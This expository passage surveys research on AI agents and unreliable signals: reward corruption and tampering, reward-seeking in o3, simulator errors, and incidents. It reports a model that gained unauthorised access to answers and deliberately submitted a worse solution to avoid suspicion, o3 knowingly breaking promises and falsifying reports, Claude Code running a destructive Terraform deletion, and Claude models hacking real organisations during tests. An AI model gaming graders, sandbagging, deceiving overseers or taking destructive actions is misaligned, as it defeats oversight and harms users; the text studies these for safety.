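Mao and colleagues tried three countermeasures with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3. The first was a written rule that the agent must find new, checkable evidence in its workspace before undoing verified work. The second was a gate that blocked irreversible actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed the action again. The third used the same gate, but only when the recent conversation showed signs that the agent was giving in or overlooking evidence.

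| Countermeasure | Runs in which the agent accepted blame | Runs in which it damaged the work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 41.9% |
| Evidence rule | 17.3% | 13.2% |
| Gate on irreversible actions | 23.1% | 11.9% |
| Gate triggered by warning signs | 18.5% | 10.8% |

All three countermeasures helped a great deal, but the test favours them because every accusation in CAVE-BENCH is false. An agent that ignored all complaints would never accept blame or damage the work. The workspace also never contains evidence that would settle the accusation, so the evidence rule is close to a ban on undoing anything. In ordinary work, many complaints are justified, and an agent under the same rule might leave a real fault in place because the proof was on a dashboard it couldn't see. Mao and colleagues suggest extending the benchmark to justified complaints, which would show how often the countermeasures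 hinder necessary repairs.

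## When can an agent trust a reward as a report on what it did?

The reward an agent observes can be much higher than its behaviour deserves. In 2016 Amodei and Clark trained an agent on a boat racing game that gave points for hitting targets. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets over and over. It lost every race but scored about 20% more than a winning strategy would have.

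A false reward can do more lasting damage than a false success message, because reinforcement learning adjusts the agent so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more common. An undeserved reward for one lap of the lagoon therefore makes another lap more likely.

### True and observed rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give a mathematical model of this problem. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard description of an agent's task. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each state. They then add a corruption function $C$, which turns the true reward $R(s)$ of a state $s$ into the reward that the agent observes:

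$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(R(s)).$$

Both rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent sees only $\hat{R}$. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. $C$ turns every true reward into 1 in the shower but changes nothing in the kitchen, where the sensor works.

This kind of corruption is harder to deal with than random noise. If a sensor's readings were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the robot could average many of them, but the shower gives a reading of 1 every time, so averaging wouldn't help.

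Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew all the facts from the start.

### Why the truth may be out of reach

Their first result is a "no free lunch" theorem. It assumes that the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1 and that the agent can't rule out any true rewards or any corruption function. Under those assumptions, every strategy $\pi$ has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst strategy there is:

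$$\text{Reg}(\pi) \geq \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{\pi'} \text{Reg}(\pi').$$

The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. In the mirror world, a state with true reward $R$ has true reward $1-R$, and a different corruption function keeps the observed rewards the same. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. If it earns a total true reward of $G$ over $t$ steps in the first world, it earns $t-G$ in the mirror world.

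Let $M$ and $m$ be the most and the least that any strategy could earn in the first world. The best strategy in the mirror world earns $t-m$. The agent's regret is $M-G$ in the first world and $(t-m)-(t-G) = G-m$ in the mirror world. The two regrets add up to $M-m$ whatever the agent does, so one of them is at least $(M-m)/2$. Applying this to the world where $M-m$ is largest gives the theorem.

Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 for showering and 0 for baking cakes, and has 100 steps. In one world these rewards are correct, and in the mirror world they are swapped. A robot that always showers earns 100 in the first world and 0 in the mirror world. One that divides its time equally earns 50 in either world, which is the most it can guarantee. More careful reasoning would not help, because the robot's observations are the same in both worlds.

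The theorem's assumptions are extreme, since designers usually know something about how a reward can go wrong. But Everitt and colleagues show that some natural restrictions are not enough. They assume that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can go anywhere and stay there, and that high rewards are plentiful. They then consider one agent that maximises the observed reward, and another that treats the observed reward as evidence and maximises its best estimate of the true reward.

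In the worst case, both agents do almost as badly as possible. With 100 potentially corrupt states, each loses 0.99 out of a possible 1 per step. The second agent fails because it can learn which reward it observes in each state but not which of those observations are false. It settles on the state that looks best, and that state may be corrupt. This would take bad luck if states were corrupted at random, but in the shower and the lagoon, the corruption is what makes the state look attractive.

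### Evidence from another place

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it. A robot in the kitchen therefore learns nothing about whether the shower's reward is real. With what Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback, the agent can learn about one state while it is in another. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether showering is useful.

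They assume that errors depend on where the agent is when it receives the information, and that it receives false information in at most $q$ places. The agent can then learn the true reward of a state if it can get information about it in either of two ways:

- from a place that the agent knows to be reliable
- from more than $2q$ places, because at most $q$ of them can be wrong and the majority must be right

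Suppose that the robot knows that at most one place gives it false information, so $q$ = 1, and that it observes the following:

| Where the robot is | Reward it observes for showering |
|---|---|
| Shower | 1 |
| Kitchen | 0 |
| Hall | 0 |
| Bedroom | 0 |

If the true reward for showering were 1, the information from three places would be false, which is more than the limit allows. If it is 0, only the shower is corrupt. The robot can therefore conclude that showering is worthless, even though its reward in the shower was perfect. If it had observations from only the shower and the kitchen, they would conflict and it could not decide between them.

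If two places could be wrong, these observations would still settle the question, because a true reward of 1 would require three errors. But the robot could not have counted on that in advance, because two of the four places might have shown 1, and then it would have needed a fifth to break the tie.

The vote is reliable only if the limit $q$ holds. If the robot's information in the kitchen, hall and bedroom all comes from the same mistaken person, one error corrupts all three places.

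Everitt and colleagues consider which training methods could meet their condition. An agent that learns human values from stories could meet it, since it can hear stories in many places and a story can describe any situation. An agent that sometimes receives a careful human evaluation in the laboratory could also meet it, if the designers have made sure that its sensors work there. Learning by watching a person is less reliable, because a person's actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states. In one of their examples, an agent misperceives the person's actions in a single state, concludes that the person likes that state, and stays there permanently. They also note that their assumption suits faulty sensors better than biased humans, who may make mistakes wherever the agent goes.

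### Choosing at random among good options

An agent with no second source can still protect itself by being less greedy. A quantilising agent, an idea that Everitt and colleagues take from Taylor (2016), first finds all the states whose observed reward is above some threshold $\delta$. It then picks one of them at random and stays there. If there are $n$ states and at most $q$ are corrupt, its average true reward is at least

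$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{q}{(1-\delta)n}\right).$$

The formula assumes that good states are common. At least half the states must have a reward of 1/2 or more, at least a tenth must have a reward of 0.9 or more, and so on. The agent must also be able to stay in any state it chooses, which is rarely possible outside simple problems.

With 1,000 states, one of which is corrupt, the best threshold is about 0.968. At least 32 states pass it, so the agent has at most a 1 in 32 chance of choosing the corrupt one, and its expected true reward is about 0.94. An agent that always went to the state with the highest observed reward could get no true reward.

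The researchers tried this in a small grid with one corrupt tile, where the observed reward was 1 and the true reward was 0. With four good tiles worth 0.9 each, a standard learning agent spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile and averaged a true reward of 0.009. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 averaged 0.765. With only one good tile, the same agent averaged 0.049, well below the 0.45 expected from choosing the good tile or the corrupt one with equal probability. Although results varied greatly from run to run, they show how much the method depends on good options outnumbering corrupt ones.

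### When the agent can write its own reward

The shower was faulty before the robot arrived, but a capable agent might be able to create such a fault itself. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagine a "delusion box", a device between the agent and the world that lets the agent replace its own observations with anything it chooses.

An agent that maximises reward will program the box to output 1 forever. Let $P$ be the probability that it has such a box, and let $\bar{r}$ be the average reward it expects if it has one but doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar{r} + (1-P)$. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

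$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar{r}}.$$

If honest work earns an average of 0.5, the agent needs to be only two-thirds sure that the box exists.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent would use the box too. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations can fake those observations, and an agent that tries to predict its observations can feed itself something simple. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has a lasting reason to leave the box alone, because observations it fabricates tell it nothing new. These are informal arguments about idealised agents with unlimited computing power. The exception also offers little practical help, because an agent that only seeks knowledge can't be relied on to do a task such as cleaning a house.

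### Removing the reason to tamper

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways an agent can interfere with its reward. The agent can change the reward function, the program that calculates the score, or feed that program false information about the world.

For the first problem, they examine agents that judge every plan by their current reward function. Let $S_t$ be the state at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ the reward function in force at that time. At time $k$, a standard agent tries to maximise the sum of $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ over future steps, which it can raise by changing $\Theta_t$. A current-reward-function agent instead maximises the sum of $R(S_t; \Theta_k)$. Switching to a reward function that always gives the maximum reward doesn't by itself raise this sum, because the agent still evaluates its plans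 with $\Theta_k$.

Such an agent may still have a reason to protect its current reward function from correction. The researchers illustrate this with a game in which the agent should collect diamonds, but its reward function at first mistakenly rewards rocks. Walking past the user corrects the mistake, and the agent can also change the settings itself.

| Agent | What it does in the game |
|---|---|
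| Standard | Changes the settings to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both |
| Current reward function, allows for how a change would affect its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current reward function, ignores how a change would affect its later actions | Walks past the user in the normal course of its work and collects diamonds |

The last agent plans as though it will keep its present objective, so it has no reason to seek or prevent a change to that objective. This result assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions and rewards only states of the world. If other agents could read the function, for example, the agent might change it in order to look cooperative.

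None of this stops an agent from deceiving its reward function. A self-driving car could exploit a fault in its GPS receiver to make it seem that it has arrived, then stop driving. Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on the raw sensor data. A car that knows it has exploited a fault doesn't believe that it has arrived, so it gets no reward. This only works if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether it has done the task. Even if both conditions hold, the designers may have chosen the wrong thing to reward, as in the boat race.

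### Feedback on an action the agent didn't take

Another approach leaves the feedback open to tampering but stops the agent from learning to tamper. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues have the agent choose two actions independently at each step. The agent carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other. The algorithm uses the rating to make the rated action more or less likely in future.

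Suppose an agent can either work or press a button. The supervisor rates working 1 and pressing the button 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to the next rating that arrives. The agent currently does each half the time.

| | Average rating for "work" | Average rating for "press" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks about the action it takes | 1 | 10 |
| Agent asks about an independently chosen action | 6 | 5 |

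In the first row, the agent learns to press the button. In the second, the extra 10 points arrive half the time whichever action the agent asks about, so both ratings rise by 5 and working still has the higher rating. The proof for the general case is similar, since corruption that adds the same amount to every rating in a given state cancels out of the expected update.

The method also requires a supervisor who can judge an action's long-term consequences, because the agent considers only the immediate rating. It can fail for what the researchers call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise only their own ratings. For example, an assistant might persuade its supervisor that persuasion is good.

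Uesato and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks encodes the feedback, and the agent can push the blocks.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it takes | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
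| Standard, with rewards it can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval at all. An agent that considers only the next rating has no reason to look for the blocks, although it will move them if it happens to pass by. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering, bringing it down to the level of an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering. The supervisor in these tests was a program trained with access to the true rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with fallible people.

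The detector caught every episode with tampering when the researchers tested it on an agent that had trained without it. But an agent that trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered unnoticed in 46% of episodes.

### Language models that improved on false rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues found that models such as Qwen2.5-Math became much more accurate at mathematics after training with random or incorrect rewards, even though training on false rewards ought to make a language model worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) credits them with demonstrating this first.

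Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, repeated the experiment with MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 problems. In one version, each answer had a 50% chance of a reward, whether or not it was right. In another, the model earned a reward for matching its own most frequent answer when that answer was wrong. Both raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score, but they had little effect on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score or lowered it. Before training, Qwen could already score higher without the usual chat formatting, and much of its gain only brought it up to that score.

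Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had seen the problems before. When they gave it the first 60% of each problem's text, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It did this for none of the problems in a newer set. They then trained Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic problems, which it couldn't have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, random rewards gave no reliable benefit, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made it worse.

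Researchers still disagree about what causes the effect of random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes it to clipping, a limit on how far one training step can change the model. With clipping, random rewards mainly alter how varied the model's answers are. The paper also says that its own training problems were probably not in Qwen's training data, but this doesn't fully answer Wu and colleagues, whose evidence concerns the test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* attributes the effect to memorisation and traces the switch from reasoning to recall to particular layers of the network. The explanations are compatible, since training that makes a model repeat the answers it already gives most often would raise its score if it had memorised those answers from the test.

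In these experiments, the training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the model, but the model never reads it, so the model may never have held a false belief. *TR-ICRL* (2026) comes closer to testing belief, because it puts reward messages in the text that the model reads while working on a problem. False messages left Qwen2.5-7B less accurate than real ones, but still more accurate than no messages. The paper suggests that the model usually returned to the same answer regardless of the message. On questions that the model always got wrong, a false message could correctly mark its answer as wrong.

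For a developer, a rising test score is weak evidence that the rewards were accurate. The difference between good and bad rewards showed up on the clean arithmetic problems but not on the famous benchmark.

### Misled or exploiting?

An agent may be in the shower by mistake, or it may be there because the sensor is broken. The 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues describes one agent of each kind. If an electrician shows both of them the short circuit, the agent that maximises its estimate of true reward will leave, while the agent that maximises observed reward will stay because it still observes a reward of 1. Better information corrects the first agent's behaviour, but it might only help the second find more broken sensors.

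The boat agent probably fits neither description, since nothing suggests that it had any idea what its designers wanted. Some language models do have some idea of what their designers want. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, then handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Such open admissions are not a dependable test, because a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without mentioning them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, instead changed what models believed about the grader and observed whether their behaviour changed. They did this in three steps:

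1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which the grader rewards one behaviour and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each showed the behaviour.

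The conflict between the grader and users matters because, if the documents said only that the grader rewards a certain coding style, a model that adopted it might have inferred that users like it too. The researchers used training instead of a statement in the prompt because a model might disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test.

They checked the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party. The exception was the version trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks, possibly because its training had not fully worked.

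The main experiment used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then could complete its work only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
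|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader in both columns. It seems to have kept its promises because it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so its 9% is no more reassuring than its 87%. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

The documents were fiction, so in a sense the researchers had misled the model. But the documents also described what the leadership wanted, so a false belief about the grader doesn't explain why the model put the grader ahead of the leadership. In one run, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the model recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the grader would only run the tests, called its plan "explicit deception" and went ahead with it.

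The late version also favoured the grader over other parties more than the early version did when choosing between coding styles, where neither option is better. This was the average across 14 sets of tasks; the increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that passed coding tests by editing the test files. On one style choice, swapping the grader's preference shifted the original model's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points and the cheating version's by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

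The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The model had no safety training, so the results don't show how the released o3 behaves. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the models' beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues are unsure how long the method will keep working, because a more capable model might notice that the belief was implanted and hide its real preferences.

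## How far can a simulator or a preview be trusted to predict an effect?

Before an agent deletes a folder or changes a server, it can look for a forecast of what the action will do. The forecast may come from a simulator, from a world model (a simulator trained on records of past actions and their results), or from a dry run, or preview, offered by the tool itself. Each forecast is a claim that the action will change the current state into a particular new one. Even forecasts that nobody designed to mislead contain errors, and small errors can do much more damage when an agent plans many steps ahead or compares many actions.

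### How small errors grow

A simulator gives each possible next state a probability. One measure of its error is the total variation distance, the share of probability it puts in the wrong places. Suppose this share is at most $\delta$ for every state and action. If chance events fall the same way in the simulation and in reality wherever possible, the simulation still matches reality after $t$ steps with probability at least $(1-\delta)^t$.

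| Error per step | Match after 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

If an agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, a 1% simulator error per step can throw off the forecast of its total reward by about 0.5 over 10 steps and 37 over 100. The forecast error can grow faster than the number of steps because an early mistake can affect every later step.

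Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved the classic result of this kind, the simulation lemma. They measure error entry by entry: every single transition probability, and the average reward of every state, must be within $\alpha$ of its true value. Let $N$ be the number of states, $T$ the number of steps that matter and $G$ the largest possible total reward over those steps. The value of any policy (a rule for choosing actions) in the simulator is then within $\varepsilon$ of its real value, provided that $\alpha$ is at most of the order of

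$$\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{N\,T\,G}\right)^2.$$

The choice of measure matters because small errors in the probabilities of individual states can add up to a large total error, which is why the formula includes $N$. If an action leads to each of 1,000 states with probability 0.001, a simulator could assign 0.002 to 500 of them and zero to the rest. Each probability is off by only 0.001, but half of the total probability is misplaced.

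The square comes from the proof. Kearns and Singh set aside transitions with a probability below some cutoff $\beta$, which the agent rarely meets. For the rest, an error of $\alpha$ is a relative error of at most $\alpha/\beta$, and these relative errors multiply over $T$ steps. A lower cutoff makes the rare transitions matter less but allows larger relative errors in the others. Setting $\beta = \sqrt{\alpha}$ balances the two effects.

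Because the lemma covers every policy, it also gives a guarantee for planning. The simulator can overestimate the policy that looks best by at most $\varepsilon$ and underestimate the best policy by at most $\varepsilon$, so the agent loses at most $2\varepsilon$ by trusting it. But the error limit has to hold in every state, including untested ones. A simulator that correctly predicts the effects of 99% of ordinary commands may still mispredict one unusual command every time.

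Many errors, on the other hand, do no harm. Jamieson, in lecture notes from the University of Washington, gives an exact formula for the difference between an action's real and simulated values under a policy $\pi$:

$$Q^\pi - \hat{Q}^\pi = \gamma\,(I - \gamma \hat{P}^\pi)^{-1}(P - \hat{P})V^\pi.$$

Here $P$ and $\hat{P}$ are the real and simulated transition probabilities, $V^\pi$ is the real value of each state, and $\gamma$ is the weight of the next step's reward relative to the present one. The term $(P-\hat{P})V^\pi$ is the simulator's error about how good the next state will be, and the inverse matrix adds up these errors along the simulated path. Confusing two equally good states therefore adds no error. For example, a forecast with the wrong timestamp is usually harmless, but one that confuses deleting a copy with deleting the original is not.

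### Why planners favour a simulator's mistakes

Suppose an agent compares three ways of freeing disk space, each of which is really worth 10. The simulator's forecast for each is independently 8 or 12, with equal probability. The agent picks the action with the highest forecast. That forecast is 12 unless all three are 8, which happens one time in eight, so it averages 11.5. The agent should therefore expect the action it picks to be worth 1.5 less than forecast, even though the simulator's forecast for any given action is right on average.

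Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse*. In their example, three options have the same true value, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average. With 30 such options, it would be about 2 too high. The curse weakens when some options are clearly better than others, but more slowly than they first thought. In a 2007 correction, they raised their figure for the average overestimate from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart.

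Overestimating the chosen action does no harm when all the options are equally good, but it does when the error makes a harmful action look best. Suppose the simulator overlooks the harm in 5% of destructive commands and rates those commands above every safe option. Searching more thoroughly can then make the outcome worse, because the agent may consider more destructive commands. An agent that considers one has a 5% chance of choosing it, while an agent that considers 20 has a 64% chance of choosing one of them if the errors are independent.

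*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives this danger a formal definition. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a simulator $\hat{P}$ is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_P(\pi) > J_P(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat{P}}(\pi') > J_{\hat{P}}(\pi),$$

where $J$ is a policy's expected total reward. The first policy is really better, but the second looks better in the simulator. If the agent can choose among all policies, including those that change over time, the paper proves that such a pair always exists, except when the simulator ranks every policy correctly or when all policies are equally good in reality or in the simulator.

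The theorem is less worrying than it sounds, because it counts even trivial reversals, such as one between policies worth 10 and 9.99. The simulation lemma rules out large reversals if the simulator is accurate enough. When every policy's simulated value is within $\varepsilon$ of its real value, the simulator can't reverse the ranking of two policies whose real values differ by more than $2\varepsilon$. The paper uses a sharper version of the lemma to derive a safe planning horizon, within which only small reversals are possible.

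Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate by Bayes' rule before comparing them. If the true values of similar actions vary about as much as the simulator's errors, the agent should halve an action's predicted advantage over the average. This requires knowing how large the errors are. An action that looks unusually good because the simulator has no data on anything like it needs a larger correction than a familiar one.

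### Planning for the worst simulator

Another remedy is to plan with a whole set of possible simulators. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust control of Markov decision processes with uncertain transition matrices*, start from the observation that the best plan can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, which planners often know only roughly. They describe the uncertainty as a set $\mathcal{P}$ of transition probabilities and look for the policy with the best worst case:

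$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} V_P^\pi.$$

Garud Iyengar published a closely related theory in the same year. Nilim and El Ghaoui had already given an algorithm for the method in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003), with the same worst-case complexity as ordinary planning. The planner can also build the set from past observations, as in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010), so that it contains the true probabilities with a chosen level of confidence.

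The drawback is that the agent becomes more cautious. Suppose archiving some files is worth 3 for certain, while deleting them is worth 10 if copies exist elsewhere and −100 if they don't. The simulator gives a 1% chance that there are no copies, but the agent considers anything up to 10% possible.

| Action | Value at 1% | Worst case, at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 3 | 3 |
| Delete | 8.9 | −1 |

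A robust agent archives the files. If the simulator was right, the agent loses 5.9 on average each time it does this. It would have deleted the files if the upper limit had been 6%, so its choice depends heavily on how wide someone made the set. If the set is too wide, the agent hardly acts, and if it is too narrow, it may not contain the truth.

Widening the probabilities also doesn't help with an effect that every simulator in the set omits. If none of them includes a tool sending the files to an outside company, the worst case doesn't include it either.

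### How well do language models forecast effects?

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as simulators of five text environments. Given the history and the next action, a model had to predict the environment's response exactly. The table compares Claude Sonnet 4.5, which saw three examples, with a small Qwen model that the researchers trained on tens of thousands of recorded interactions. For the last column, agents carried out plans in the trained simulator, and the researchers then replayed those plans in the real environment. The column gives the success rate of the replayed plans divided by the agents' success rate when they worked in the real environment from the start.

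| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Trained model | Replayed plans, relative success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 77% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| Science experiments | 73% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| Text adventure | 49% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| Online shop | 57% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| Software tools | 0% | 48.9% | Not tested |

Exact matching is a harsh standard, especially for software tools, where one result can have many wordings. In the online shop, though, an agent could still plan a purchase around products that the simulator made up. Averages also hide some large failures. GPT-4o mini completed every text adventure in the simulator, but only 69% of its plans worked in the real game. It had succeeded there 97% of the time when it could react to what happened.

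Errors over several steps are also a problem on websites and desktop computers. In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked three models which of two similar screens would follow an action. The models were right 77% to 86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they had to write a complete procedure, only 50% to 65% of their procedures matched the relevant tutorial. When they were given the tutorial, 85% to 95% matched. The test was small and the models are now old, but the pattern fits the simulation lemma. Agents that simulated future steps without tutorials gained nothing from looking more than two steps ahead, while those with tutorials did best looking about three steps ahead.

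*Qwen-AgentWorld*, published by Alibaba's Qwen Team in June 2026, reports a broader test in which models predicted the responses to 2,170 real actions in settings from search engines to phone apps. A judge model rated each prediction against the real response for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The team's own simulator scored highest, with 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 with 58.3. These scores are ratings, not percentages of correct predictions. The best score for web search was only 37.8. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five qualities, so a prediction can closely resemble a real response and still get the facts wrong.

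The team also found that, during training, its simulator began adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" because they earned higher ratings from the judge. An agent that consulted such a simulator would have seen reassurance unrelated to its action. To counter this, the team based a tenth of the reward on programs that check for exact correctness, and told the judge to require an exact match wherever only one answer could be right.

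A forecast is more useful if it comes with a reliable estimate of its uncertainty. The system in *MLE-World* (2026) predicts how a machine learning program will run and gives a probability to each outcome, such as a clean run or a particular type of error. It uses the probability of the most likely outcome to decide whether to run the program for real. That works well for experiments, where a real run takes only time. An agent can't safely test an irreversible action by taking it, so an uncertain forecast is a reason to look for other evidence or not take the action.

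### Training on simulated tools

Developers also use simulated tools to train and test agents. The idea of having a language model simulate the tools goes back to ToolEmu, a 2023 system for finding risky behaviour without running real tools. Simulation also saves time, since calls to outside services can greatly slow training (*GTM*, 2025).

The results depend on the information and instructions the simulator is given. The Qwen Team trained an agent on simulated tools and then tested it on Tool Decathlon, a set of tasks in 32 real applications. Its success rate fell slightly, from 32.4% to 31.5%. The team then gave the simulator details of the hidden state, such as database contents and permissions, and told it to produce errors and partial results. An agent trained on this simulator reached 36.1%.

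In web search, an agent trained in simulated worlds outscored one trained on a live search engine, 50.3 to 45.6, on a test of real searches. The simulated search results were designed to leave out full answers, so the first agent learned to open the pages, whereas the second learned to rely on the summaries. The higher score doesn't show that the simulator can predict what a real search will return, since the agent learned this useful habit in worlds where every fact was false.

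*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports another case in which training in a simulator worked better than training in a real environment, this time on office tasks. It also describes a recurring failure it calls "hallucination drift", in which the simulator's responses diverge from those of any real environment as an agent explores situations missing from the simulator's training. An agent that plans with a simulator may also end up in such situations, because the simulator's errors there can make an action look attractive.

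Documentation alone is a poor basis for a simulator. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated versions of 14 tools from the office program Lark with 50 records of real use. Simulators based only on the documentation returned generic errors. Adding observations of the tools' behavior roughly tripled the similarity between simulated and real responses. Documentation can also leave out side effects, and a simulator based on it will probably miss them too. Its forecast would then agree with the tool's description without being independent evidence for it.

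### What a dry run leaves out

A dry run uses the real tool's own rules, so it is usually better evidence than a language model's prediction, but it still depends on the information it starts from. For example, Terraform, a program that sets up cloud computers from written descriptions, keeps a state file that records the resources it manages. Its `plan` command compares the description with this record and the current condition of the recorded resources, then lists what it would create, change or delete. If a server is missing from the state file, the plan treats it as though it didn't exist.

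A preview can also leave out what other systems do in response. A preview of deleting a customer's record might correctly list one deletion but omit that a separate program will then cancel the customer's orders. Some problems appear only during execution, as when a service refuses the fifth of ten changes and leaves the job half done.

The preview may also describe a different situation from the one the action runs in. *False Prophets* (2026) gives the example of a forecast that assumed a setting contained the location of a work folder, but on the actual machine the setting was empty and the command deleted system files. Even a correct preview can go out of date if somebody changes a file before the agent acts. Terraform can save a plan and won't apply it if the state file has changed since, but this protects only against changes recorded in the state file.

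### The Grigorev incident

On 26 February 2026 Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs online courses, was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud with Terraform. Fortune (2026) traced the loss of his production database to a mistake in setting up a new laptop, which left the automation with wrong information about what was "real". According to Grigorev's account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, he had added the website to the Terraform set-up that already ran his course platform to save $5 to $10 a month, although Claude advised him to keep them separate. He had also recently changed computers, and Terraform's state file was still on the old one.

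Without that file, Terraform planned to create everything from scratch. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the process, but Terraform had already created some of them. He asked Claude to find and delete the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied an archive containing the old state file from his old computer. Claude unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with the old one without Grigorev noticing. Claude then said that `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file, would be a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let Claude go ahead.

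If the command had run before the files were swapped, it would presumably have deleted only the duplicates. It ran after the swap and deleted the live course platform, including a database with two and a half years of students' work and its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a backup that Grigorev couldn't see in his account and restored the database about 24 hours after the deletion.

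The first plan was calculated correctly from an empty record, and its odd length made Grigorev suspect that something was wrong. He doesn't describe reviewing a plan before the deletion, which ran with automatic approval. A new preview at that point would have listed the live database, and he would probably have stopped. A preview from before the archive arrived would have listed only the duplicates and falsely reassured him. Even an up-to-date list might not have shown that the backups would disappear with the database, which he hadn't expected.

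Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent. He now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself. He also keeps the state file in shared online storage, so a new computer starts from the same record as the old one. That removes the original fault, though a plan will still omit anything someone created outside Terraform and never added to the file.

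## What happened when models were told that the real internet was a simulation?

Grigorev's agent destroyed a live platform because a file described the wrong set of machines. Telling an agent that none of the machines are real can cause a wider error, because the agent may then interpret every later message on that assumption. Between January and July 2026, Anthropic told four Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The models could in fact reach the internet, and they broke into real organisations' systems.

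All four models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which measure how well a model can attack computers. The model is given a fictional scenario in which it has to break into a target machine to retrieve a secret, the "flag". Irregular, a company that tests models for Anthropic, built the exercises. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company knew that the machines were connected to the internet. The prompts set no limits on where to look for the flag. The models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's released products, because the tests measure what a model can do by itself.

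The four incidents comprised seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of work.

| Model | Runs | How the exercise went wrong | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
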